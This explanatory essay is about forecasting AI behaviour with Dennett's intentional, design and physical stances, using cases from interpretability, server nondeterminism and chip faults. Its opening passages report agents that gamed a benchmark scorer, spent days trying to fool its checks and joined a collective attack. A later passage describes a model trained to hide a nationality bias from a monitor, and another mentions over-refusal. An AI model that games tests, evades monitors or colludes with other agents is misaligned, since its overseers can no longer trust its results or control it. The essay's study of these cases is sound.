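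Beliefs matter as much as goals in this account. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They soon found another way to produce answers that would have earned full marks. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they spent days trying to fool that check. Someone who knew that the agents wanted to pass, but didn't know about this belief, would have expected them to submit their answers within hours.

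The same attribution makes sense of some other surprising behavior. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments, which looks irrational for an agent that wants to pass. Some of them believed they had already seen evidence that would disqualify them, so they had less to lose. A leading agent also hoped Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it had to attack. It appeared to lose interest when others found no connection, although its record ends soon afterwards.

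But the investigators worked all this out after the attack, and one of them titled a personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A commenter on that account suggested that the system may simply try very hard to complete its task, with communication and concealment as useful steps. That is close to METR's explanation but leads to a broader forecast, that such agents might do something similar on tasks with no scorer.

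A single motive also doesn't fit every agent. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator whose summary has the same title as the full report, lists other reasons agents gave for joining, including finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared resources. Agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, though they put great effort into misleading the scorer. Some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. A LessWrong post about the investigation mentions an agent that declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. The agents ran on only a few models, and mostly on one, so attributing a goal to the model can't explain why one agent refused while hundreds joined.

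The evidence also has limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems, which were often unreliable, to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts. They inferred the agents' motives largely from their written reasoning, but Lindsey and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer. In one case, Claude started from an answer it was aiming for and invented an intermediate step that led to it. The Hugging Face agents wrote their reasoning as they acted and often then did what it described, so it is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, but it isn't a direct record of what caused their actions.

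METR has proposed questions for future investigations, and answering them would lead to forecasts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the questions include whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior. A forecaster could use the agent's goals to answer the first question, but would need the training history to answer the second.

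### When a feature is named after a goal

Some of the disagreement disappears if researchers find a model's goals among its internal mechanisms. The feature for reward-model biases is an internal mechanism, but people predict from it by reasoning that the model wants to please reward models. Davies and Khakzar distinguish work on what a network represents from work on the operations it performs, and regard explanations of behavior and of internals as complementary. A feature named "secretly" is a finding about what the network represents, but anyone forecasting from that name still has to assume that the model will behave as a secretive person would.

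That assumption can be wrong. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "poison", apparently because the model had recognized someone else's trick. Similar words appeared in the model that had learned to cheat, but there they seemed to reflect its own intentions. A forecaster who saw only the word "fraud" couldn't tell whether the model had detected a deception or intended one.

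Smith and colleagues describe a harder case, in which researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications and rewarded it for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. It might have been planning to hide its bias from the monitor, or have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some people. An internal feature active in those summaries could be named "hiding bias" or "critical tone", and both names would fit the training cases. If somebody removed the monitor and told the model so, a model that was planning would probably start mentioning nationality, while a model with a reflex would keep writing as before.

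Naming a feature after a goal adds a prediction about what the model will do when its circumstances change, and that prediction needs testing. Forecasting from mechanisms and forecasting from goals therefore remain different methods. Many useful mechanisms also can't sensibly be named after a goal, such as the one Claude uses to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

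### A fair contest

None of the studies described here compares forecasts from mechanisms with forecasts from goals on the same unseen behavior. Goals seem likely to forecast better for most everyday questions about current models, because anyone can easily attribute a goal and apply it to any prompt, while circuit tracing gives useful results for only some prompts. Mechanisms seem better for predicting unusual errors and the effects of altering the model. But these judgments are based on separate studies that used different tests.

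A direct test could use an agent that writes software. The researchers would prepare 400 tasks, some of them impossible, and ask of each impossible one whether the agent will admit failure or claim success. They would use half the tasks to let four teams study the agent:

| Team | What it may use |
|---|---|
| Goals | The agent's outputs and written reasoning |
| Numbered features | Activations and circuits, with features identified only by number |
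| Named features | The same activations and circuits, with a name for each feature |
| Baseline | Past rates of admitting failure, and a linear probe |

Every team would get the same number of hours and would give a probability for each impossible task in the other half. The researchers would then run the agent on each of those tasks at least 20 times and compare the teams' log losses.

The number of impossible tasks matters most. Suppose one team's true advantage is 0.1 nats per task, and the difference between the two teams' losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across tasks. The test would then need about 200 impossible tasks in the second half to have an 80% chance of finding a clear difference, so nearly all the tasks in that half would have to be impossible. The teams shouldn't know that most are impossible, because they could use it to guess.

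Some of the test tasks should differ from those the teams studied. The agent might have to prepare accounts instead of writing software, or learn that a person will check its work by hand. The baseline may be hard to beat on familiar tasks, as Google DeepMind's results suggest. The researchers should also repeat the test on several models, since a method that works on one model could fail on another.

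The teams with access to activations would want to look at the agent's internals while it reads a test task, before it writes anything. Predictions made this way would be useful for a monitor that has to stop an action in time, but they belong in a separate contest because the goals team has no comparable information.

Comparing the two feature teams would test the idea that mechanisms and goals merge. Both would have the same measurements, but only one would know that feature 20,417 was called "secretly". If that team forecast better on the unfamiliar tasks, its advantage would have come from what people know about secretive behavior, whereas worse forecasts would mean the names had misled it.

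## When outputs depend on the hardware

A chatbot can give different replies to the same prompt even when developers set it to always pick the most probable token. Because the weights and the prompt haven't changed, predicting which reply will appear might seem to require studying the physics of the chips.

### Rounding and near ties

Computers store most of a network's numbers with a limited number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. If it adds 0.4 to 100, the exact answer is 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101:

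(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

Suppose the network gets its score for the token "Queens" by doing this addition and then subtracting 100, and that its score for "New" is 0.5. "Queens" scores 0 and loses with the upper order of addition, but scores 1 and wins with the lower one. If "New" had scored 5, "New" would have won either way, so rounding changes the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. But near ties are more likely to occur somewhere in a long reply, and once one token differs, the network is continuing a different text.

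*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, measured how far replies to the same prompt diverge. The open model Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random choice turned off. The first 102 tokens were the same in every reply. Then 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". In total there were 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

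Two of these replies picked at random would match in full less than 8 percent of the time, so a prediction of the exact text would very probably be wrong. But a prediction that the reply would place Feynman's birth in New York City would have been right every time, since Queens is part of the city.

### Other people's requests

Thinking Machines argues that chatbots' replies vary because the number of requests a server handles together changes. The software fixes the order of additions in advance, but that order depends on the number of requests. The variation is often attributed instead to graphics chips doing many additions at once and combining the results in whatever order they finish. However, a graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time.

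Servers process requests in groups, called batches. Suppose a calculation adds 1,000 numbers for each request. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can do the whole sum for one request. With only one request, most of the cores would be idle, so the software may split the sum among several cores and then add their subtotals. This moves the brackets, as in the example with 100 and 0.4. A user can't see how busy the server is, so the reply seems to her to vary at random.

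Thinking Machines generated 1,000 replies to a prompt about Richard Feynman using software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all the replies were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on this method for SGLang, a program that runs language models.

The fixed order makes replies slower because it sometimes leaves part of the chip idle. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first fixed-order version and 42 with an improved one. Thinking Machines had put little work into making its version fast, so the slowdown may since have shrunk.

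Rounding can also affect what a network learns. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the replies and another adjusts the weights, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. In one experiment by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two programs computed identical probabilities, and also when a standard statistical correction was applied instead.

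### Cores that miscalculate

A chip that rounds is working as designed, but a defective core may get a sum wrong. Engineers call such an error silent data corruption if the hardware doesn't signal it. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes these "mercurial" cores in Google's data centers and reports a few per several thousand machines.

The errors can be oddly specific. Reid's *Silent data corruptions at scale* summarizes a case in which engineers at Meta traced a fault to a single processor core. It correctly computed the integer part of 1.1 to the power of 52 as 142, but gave 0 for 1.1 to the power of 53, which should be 156. Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* relays Hochschild's example of a core that encrypted data wrongly in a way that only that core could undo. Encrypting and decrypting a file on that core would not have revealed the fault.

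Training a large model takes thousands of chips and often lasts months, so even rare defects turn up regularly. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found 18 incidents and 13 faulty graphics chips in 35 million chip-hours of training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. At that rate, a run on 10,000 chips would have an incident about every eight days.

Other companies' figures are of the same order. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. It also reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 chips. All these figures are counts of detected corruption or estimates based on it, so the true rates may be higher. Silent corruption is still a problem,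 and *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists it among the failures Meta had to deal with on its new AMD chips.

Testing chips before use isn't enough. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective graphics chips, also at ByteDance. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40 percent appeared after about a year of use. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy computing gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits until they make arithmetic errors.

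### What wrong sums do to a network

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests for silent corruption. They trained the same model on each one and on a healthy machine. During pretraining, the log loss was nearly identical on the faulty and healthy machines, but the weights gradually drifted apart.

Different weights aren't necessarily worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on sets of multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from those of the healthy machine's model no more than they would have if the training examples had been in a different order. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of training on a reading-comprehension task, and the resulting model's accuracy was zero, compared with 91 percent for the healthy machine's.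 Guessing would have scored far higher, so the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers.

The loss can also be a poor guide to which errors do harm. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits in two small models during training. Errors in some parts of the network made the loss jump, but the effect faded as training continued. Errors in the numbers that determine which earlier tokens the network draws on barely changed the loss at first but caused the largest lasting differences.

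When the loss does jump, engineers usually suspect their code. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs that began from the same saved weights. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and then jumped in later runs at different steps. A programming error would normally cause a jump at the same step each time, so the engineers took the machines offline and confirmed that one chip was defective.

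### Finding the bad chip

The most direct way to catch an error is to do the same calculation on two chips and compare the results. This works only if chips without defects always produce identical results, so engineers first have to fix the order of the additions. Otherwise, a mismatch could be due to ordinary rounding. Zheng and colleagues report that fixing the order had no measurable effect on training speed at ByteDance, whereas it slowed replies in Thinking Machines' test.

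Their system has two groups of chips repeat the same training step on the same data. It finds the group where the results diverge, then compares each stage of the calculation with a healthy group's until it reaches one chip. Using the original data matters because many faults appear only with particular inputs. At ByteDance, standard stress tests caught fewer than 40 percent of defective chips. Lei and colleagues, also working with ByteDance, say that such tests catch about 70 percent. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless they cover different tests or chips.

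Doing every calculation twice would be very expensive. Lei and colleagues therefore start with cheaper checks, including a checksum for multiplying grids of numbers. Suppose a chip has to multiply these two grids:

| First grid | Second grid | Correct product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The rows of the product add up to 41 and 93. A shorter way to get these totals is to add up the rows of the second grid, giving 11 and 15, and multiply the first grid by those sums. This gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a defective core put 54 where 50 should be, the second row of the product would add up to 97, which doesn't match the 93 from the shorter method.

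Rounding can also make the totals disagree slightly, and Ma and colleagues couldn't get reliable results from checksums. Lei and colleagues reduced the problem by using more precise totals. When a result still looks suspicious, their system repeats the calculation while the chip would otherwise be idle and compares the two results bit by bit. The system slowed training by 0.86 percent.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes a method that looks for weight changes that seem likely to do harm, rather than checking individual calculations. When it finds such a change, it repeats the latest training step.

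### Three faults in Claude

In August 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed the decline to three faults in the systems that run the model:

| Fault | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers for 0.8 percent of requests at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour |
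| Configuration | A faulty setting on some servers sometimes gave a high probability to very unlikely tokens | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code |
| Compiler | The program that translates code into instructions for Google's TPU chips had a hidden bug | The program sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration |

The compiler bug shows how hard it can be to separate such causes. Parts of the calculation used different levels of precision, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. Anthropic had worked around one effect of this in December 2024. In August, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

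Three people who noticed the decline might have explained it differently:

| | Suspects | Expects |
|---|---|---|
| User reasoning from Claude's motives | Claude isn't trying hard | Better answers to more interesting tasks, or after a request for more effort |
| User reasoning from its training | Anthropic retrained Claude and made it worse | The same decline for everyone, wherever they use that version |
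| Engineer | Something changed in the servers or their software | Differences between servers and platforms, starting when new software went live |

The engineer's expectations fit best. Laziness or a flaw from training should have appeared on every platform running the same weights, but the configuration and compiler faults didn't affect Claude on other companies' platforms. A user whose request went to the wrong server was also likely to have her next messages sent there, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

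Other users reasoned from Anthropic's motives instead and suspected that it had made Claude worse on purpose. Anthropic addressed such accusations directly (Willison, 2025), saying that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check its whole account, but stray Thai characters are easier to explain as an accident than as a way to save money.

Still, Anthropic's engineers took weeks to find the causes. A routine change on August 29 sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them to the change. Their tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The compiler bug also appeared and disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineer's approach would have suggested the right places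 to look, but nobody had used it to predict these faults.

### How much is left for physics

In principle, a complete physical description would predict all of these outputs, as it would for Dennett's chess computer, but most of them could also be predicted without one.

The replies about Feynman varied because of the number format and the software's rule for splitting up sums. Someone who knew both, along with the weights, the prompt and the batches, could work out the exact reply without considering the voltages in the chips. A user can't do this because she lacks information about other people's requests. The chips were working properly, and a change to the software fixed the variation.

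The Claude faults were of the same kind. Even the compiler bug, which looked erratic, depended on how the software handled particular calculations, and Anthropic avoided it by switching to an exact method. This software is separate from both the weights and the chip, either of which people may mean by a network's "implementation". Predicting what the software will do requires the design stance, applied at a lower level than "Claude answers questions helpfully".

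A defective core is different because its design gives the wrong prediction. According to the design, 1.1 to the power of 53 is 156, and this core returns 0. But even here, a forecaster may not need physics. Once engineers have seen the core return 0 several times, they can predict that it will do so again, just as a driver can predict that her car won't start on cold mornings without knowing why. They can also replace the chip and expect the error to disappear. (Replacement wouldn't have been so simple for Thompson's evolved circuit, which depended on the particular piece of silicon where it evolved.)

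Knowing the design also helps predict what happens after an error. Computers store a number's size in a few bits called the exponent. Flipping one of these bits from 0 to 1 can multiply the number by 256, and flipping it back divides the number by 256. Xia and colleagues point out that small numbers have more zeros in their exponents, so random flips tend to enlarge them. They therefore multiplied the numbers that training uses to adjust the weights by a power of two. This made a flip more likely to shrink a number, which does much less harm than enlarging it.

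Even detailed studies of hardware faults may not work at the level of physics. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes more than three million hours of simulator time spent simulating faults in the logic gates of a graphics chip. When bits flipped, usually more than one flipped at once, so engineers who test their systems with single flips may get misleading results. But a logic gate is still a part with a function, and the simulation inserts faults rather than deriving them from the behavior of the silicon.

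Physics is most useful for predicting when a defective chip will fail. Ma and colleagues found that one of their faulty machines rarely made errors when they checked its work after every stage of the calculation, but made errors at every training step when they checked only once per step. The frequent checks had probably kept the chips less busy. Nothing in the machine's design explains why its arithmetic would depend on how busy the chips are, but heat and electrical stress might.

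Such faults hardly matter when predicting a single reply. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that a typical defective AI chip gives a wrong output about once in 1,100 hours of testing. Suppose that one chip in a thousand is defective, and that a reply keeps eight chips busy for a minute. A hardware error would then affect about one reply in eight million, and many of those errors wouldn't change a word. Defective chips vary widely, however. Some of those tested failed every time they repeated the calculation that had exposed the fault, while others almost never did.

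Silent corruption is close to certain in a training run that uses 10,000 chips for months. Planners can predict roughly how often it will happen from the records of earlier runs, without any physics. They would need physics to predict which chip will fail next and when, and nobody in these studies could do that. The vendor's explanation about changing resistance came only after the chips had failed.

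## What a failed forecast shows and when to change stance

When a forecast based on a chatbot's beliefs and goals fails, the forecaster should usually look for causes other than a defective chip first, because defective chips spoil few replies. She may have misjudged what the chatbot believed or wanted, or met a kind of input for which beliefs and goals are a poor guide. The intentional stance may also never have suited the system. Each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

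### One misspelled word

Suppose a forecaster assumes that a proofreading assistant wants a letter to be right, and so expects it to correct every misspelling. The assistant leaves "recieve" unchanged.

Perhaps the word was part of a quotation that the assistant was trying to keep exact. In that case, the forecaster attributed the wrong aim to the assistant. She can check by moving the word outside the quotation marks and, in a separate test, by telling the assistant that it may correct quotations. If it fixes the word both times, she has a better attribution, and it also predicts how the assistant responds to new instructions.

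Or perhaps the letter came from a scanner that inserted invisible characters into some words, so the network received unusual tokens. No sensible aim would lead the assistant to correct "recieve" in typed letters but not in scanned ones. To conclude that the stance fails for scanned letters, the forecaster has to show that the failures are concentrated there and that her forecasts still do well elsewhere. She also has to be able to identify the troublesome inputs before seeing the replies, so she can't define them as "inputs it gets wrong". Researchers can do this for glitch tokens by using the vocabulary and the embeddings to find likely ones.

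Finally, the program might only replace words on a fixed list of misspellings that doesn't include "recieve". Such a program might also change the surname "Thier" to "Their" on an envelope. A single failure, however bad, can't show that the intentional stance never suited the program. To show this, the forecaster also has to review the successes and find that the list predicts them as well as attributing to the program a wish to get the letter right.

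*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a useful test for such cases, the "unity condition", under which we may use concepts such as belief and desire only when they unify episodes that otherwise have little in common. An assistant working on a letter might fix a spelling, notice that June 31 doesn't exist and ask which of two addresses is current. The aim of getting the letter right connects all three actions, while a word list would account only for the first. The program with the list does the same thing every time, much like a thermostat, so it gives a belief or desire no varied episodes to unify.

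In *Two Contrasts*, Dennett (1991) accepts that any part of even our everyday psychology of people might in principle be overthrown. But a forecaster who gives up the intentional stance won't necessarily do better with the design or physical stance. *Making the “stance” explicit* gives the example of very large flocks of birds, whose complex patterns none of the three stances explains well.

### Excuses that always work

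A forecaster can always blame a failure on the beliefs or goals she attributed. Suppose she predicted that the assistant would correct "recieve" and it didn't. She can say it was preserving a quotation. If there was no quotation, she can say it thought the writer was joking, and if the letter was solemn, that it wanted the writer to learn to spell. McGregor and colleagues proved that every system has some set of beliefs and goals that fits its behavior, so she can always find another explanation of this kind.

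A revised attribution must forecast new cases better than both the old attribution and the base rate do. The failure that prompted the revision doesn't count as a new case. The new cases should include some where the old and new attributions give different forecasts, such as misspellings inside quotation marks.

The number of revisions also matters. If a forecaster tries 20 worthless attributions on the same five yes-or-no cases, and each amounts to an independent series of coin flips, there is about a 47 percent chance that at least one will get all five right. She therefore has to test the one she keeps on another fresh set.

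The same rule applies to the other stances. "There must have been a gap in the training" and "the server must have had a problem" can also excuse any error.

She shouldn't revise too quickly either. If she gives each of ten outcomes a probability of 0.9, she should expect about one miss. If those probabilities are right and the cases are independent, she will still miss three or more about 7 percent of the time. She would miss four or more only about 1 percent of the time, so that many misses would be a good reason to look for a cause.

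### Two cents short

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay about thirty years older than the collection it appears in, Stich (2011) argues against Dennett that people often question someone's reasoning before they question what he knows or wants. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich first assumes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat.

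Part of Stich's objection is that the intentional stance, if held to its ideal of rationality, rules out explanations that people often give and find useful. An ideally rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never contradict itself. Anyone who sticks to that ideal can't say that an astronaut set the controls wrongly because he miscalculated or forgot about an asteroid he could see through the window.

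Dennett replied to Stich in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). In earlier work that Stich quotes, Dennett had held that a person whose beliefs contradict each other has no coherent intentional description. The lemonade stand suggests why someone might think so. Suppose the lemonade costs 12 cents and the boy gives 11 cents change from a quarter. If he believed that 12 and 11 make 25, he should say so when asked, but he would probably deny it. If he believed he was handing over 13 cents, he should be unable to see that the coins come to 11. It is hard to name a belief that fits everything he does, and saying that he slipped doesn't identify one.

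Stich is right about how people forecast. Someone who knows that the boy gets one sum in five wrong will predict the change he gives better than someone who assumes perfect arithmetic. But this knowledge is about how well the boy's mind works, not about what a rational agent would do, so the forecaster is already partly using the design stance. The chess player did the same when he assumed the machine looks only four moves ahead.

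Stich also explains which errors surprise us. We interpret other people by imagining ourselves in their place, an idea he finds in the philosopher W. V. Quine, and we know that we make mistakes ourselves. In one of his examples, Oscar, a safety engineer, has data that logically imply a dangerous explosion, but we excuse him because nobody proves the theorem needed to show this until six months after the accident. Otto, a lower-ranking employee, has memorized the instruction to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. He is paying attention and sees the light, but claims that ordering an evacuation never occurred to him. We can't imagine making that mistake, so we suspect a hidden motive.

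Many of a chatbot's mistakes look like Otto's. GPT-4 could usually decode a cipher with a shift of 3 but almost never one with a shift of 2, and a person who did that would seem to be pretending. Observers who judge a network's mistakes by what is normal for people will therefore tend to look for hidden motives where an account of its training predicts the errors better.

An error does not always mean that training went wrong. Stich points out that natural selection can favor false beliefs. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to avoid every similar food, including many that are safe. Likewise, if developers penalize harmful answers much more heavily than needless refusals, they may get a chatbot that refuses harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The forecaster could describe the chatbot as wrongly believing that those requests are dangerous, but even without that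 description, she has reason to expect more such refusals because of the penalties.

### Which stance to try next

This table suggests where to start with five common questions and what to do if the forecasts fail.

| Question | Stance to try first | Sign of failure | Test to run | Stance to try next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will it typically reply? | Intentional, applied to the assistant character | Forecasts score no better than the base rate | Revise the belief or goal and forecast new requests | Design: what did post-training reward? |
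| Which errors will it repeat? | Design, starting from the training objective and data | Errors don't become more common on rarer tasks or answers | Give it the facts it may be missing, or state the aim explicitly | Intentional, if its answers change as a belief or goal would predict |
| How will it handle a rare input? | Design, starting from the vocabulary and training text | Inputs that should be safe also fail | Express the same content in common words and characters | Design at a lower level: which learned mechanism fails? |
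| What will change after retraining? | Design, starting from what the new training rewards | Behavior changes on tasks unlike the new training | Give the old and new versions the same fresh requests | Intentional: what sort of character would suit the new training? |
| Why can't anyone repeat this output? | Design, starting from random token choice and the serving software | Outputs still vary with random choice off and the order of additions fixed | Run the same weights and full input on other hardware | Physical: which chip is faulty, and under what conditions? |

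Moving down a stance isn't always the right response to a failed forecast, as Vermaas and colleagues found with artifacts. After retraining, for example, the forecaster may need to move up. When models became hostile after training on insecure code, their hostility was easier to understand as a change of character than as a coding habit.

After repeated errors, the design stance is the first one to try, because two systems with the same beliefs and goals can make different mistakes. Stich recounts Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that both act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely copy Mary's, while Sally runs a different program. Mary's beliefs and desires predict both robots' everyday actions equally well, but Sally's delays and errors may not match Mary's.

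### An invented case: the wrong dates

In this hypothetical case, an assistant that schedules deliveries starts getting dates wrong. For example, when a customer asks for delivery 30 days after an order, the assistant gives a date two days too late. An engineer considers three explanations.

She may have misread the assistant's aim. She thought it was trying to count 30 calendar days, but it may be skipping weekends to find a day when someone will be there to receive the delivery. Or its training may have included too few examples of counting past the end of a month. Or the hardware or software that serves the model may be faulty. Before running any test, she gives these explanations probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

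She then runs the same weights and prompts on other hardware, and the error disappears. If an aim or a gap in training caused the error, it should appear on any hardware that runs those weights. She therefore estimates the probability of this result at only 0.05 under either explanation, to allow for an intermittent error. Under a serving fault, she estimates it at 0.8 rather than 1 because the other hardware might have the same fault.

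| Explanation | Probability before | Probability of this result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken reading of its aim | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| Gap in training | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.16 |
| Serving fault | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.64 |

The products add up to 0.125, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The initially least likely explanation is now the most likely, but there is still more than a one in three chance that it is wrong. This is enough to justify moving deliveries to the other hardware, which costs little, but probably not replacing the servers. If a second, independent comparison had the same result and the same likelihoods, the probability of a fault would rise to about 0.97. Repeating the same prompt on the same two machines wouldn't count as an independent comparison.

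The result also depends on her initial probabilities. If she had given a serving fault a probability of 0.01 and divided the rest in the same proportions, the first test would have raised it to only 0.14.

If the error had persisted on the other hardware, the probability of a fault would have fallen to about 0.02. The odds between the other two explanations would have stayed at five to four, because the result was equally likely under both. The engineer could then have told the assistant to count calendar days, including weekends. Suppose this would correct the dates with a probability of 0.8 if she had misread the assistant's aim, and 0.1 otherwise. If it did correct them, the probability that she had misread the aim would rise to about 0.9. Under the rule against rescue, she would still have to use that aim to predict new dates.

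The engineer may also have overlooked an explanation. Many assistants get today's date from hidden text that another program adds to the prompt. If that program supplied the wrong date only on the first server, the error would disappear on the other hardware even though every chip was working. The assistant would have reasoned correctly from a false belief, and the intentional stance would have predicted its answers well. To rule this out, the engineer must make sure the hidden text is identical in both runs.

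### Explanations for different people

There is a more general dispute about whether one stance deserves priority. Dennett takes the pragmatic view that we should use whichever stance predicts well enough for the effort. But people who receive a decision usually want to know whether it was justified, and they can't learn that from a good forecast alone.

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that explanations in terms of reasons are often enough for this purpose. A council that bans tall buildings can explain that it wants to protect nearby recreational facilities, and nobody expects an account of the councillors' brain activity. Zerilli thinks machines that do the same jobs as people should meet the same standard, other things being equal. Reasons are brief enough to understand, and they also let people predict what the system will do with other inputs. For example,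 one network distinguished wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. Someone who learns that the network "believes" snow indicates a wolf can reject its reasoning without an account of its weights.

Zerilli allows for exceptions, including malfunctions and explanations that predict badly. A reason may also be accurate but hard to interpret. A program might predict that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. A doctor who knew only that asthma raised the predicted chance of recovery might give these patients less care.

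His argument is weaker for chatbots that act on their own. He discusses networks that sort or score cases, and he assumes they are too simple to have deceptive motives. That assumption is unsafe for agents like those that spent days trying to fool a scorer.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that different people need different kinds of explanation, and uses Marr's levels to sort them. His main example is a program that estimates the risk of lending to someone:

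| Person | Question | Example of what they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | What does it do? | The program expects the year first in a date of birth |
| Loan officer | Why? | A score of 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Applicant | Why? | A low income counted against the application |
| Regulator | Why? | Whether a foreign birthplace raises the score |
| Software engineer | How? | The categories the program has learned to use |
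| Hardware engineer | Where? | Which components store and process the data |

The "why" questions here are about things in the world that the program responds to, such as incomes and birthplaces, so an applicant may learn more from facts about lending than from looking inside the network. People other than engineers sometimes need to ask "where" too, as customers may want to know which country's laws cover their data.

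In the invented delivery case, customers would need to know which dates to check, and the engineer would need to know which server had failed. Saying that the assistant "wanted" to avoid weekends would mislead them if the cause was a serving fault.

*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) objects that Zednik's scheme considers only what people need to know and leaves out social and normative values. In the loan example, an applicant could understand exactly how the bank used her birthplace and still have good grounds to object. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a paper by Yishan Zhou and David Danks adds that the people most affected by a system often can't follow a technical explanation. These are good arguments for offering several explanations, but they don't show that an explanation in terms of reasons is accurate in any particular case.

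### Good predictions and misleading words

Describing a chatbot in terms of beliefs and goals can mislead people even when the description predicts well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker, and that people who think of it that way may expect it to have many other human traits. The paper retells a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which a very intelligent octopus listens to messages between two stranded people, learns to predict what they will say, and eventually impersonates one of them. The other person doesn't notice until a good reply depends on circumstances the octopus can't observe.

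Anyone who had treated the octopus as a fellow castaway would have predicted most of its replies well, and nothing in that record would have indicated the failure. This is a good argument for testing forecasts on unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't show that the person should have used another stance for the ordinary messages. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* makes the related point that idealized scientific models can still help people understand things they misrepresent.

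Zerilli describes a case in which the difference matters more. A program uses prisoners' age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data, to predict who will reoffend. An explanation that cites race might predict the program's scores accurately, although the program never receives anyone's race. Zerilli considers such an explanation partly misleading but still valuable. However, a prisoner who relied on it would wrongly expect someone of another race with the same age and record to get a different score. A forecaster should test any attribution on new cases like this one.

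Avoiding words like "believes" and "wants" doesn't remove the danger. *Making the “stance” explicit* gives the example of calling GPT "just a text predictor". This describes its original training correctly, but "just" implies that no other description would help to predict it. Someone who accepted that about a modern chatbot might not ask what it learned from post-training, or what it thinks its user wants. A forecaster can avoid both mistakes by saying where her description has worked. If she writes that "on typed English letters, the assistant acts as if it wants to correct the spelling", a reader with a scanned letter knows to test whether the description still holds before relying on it.
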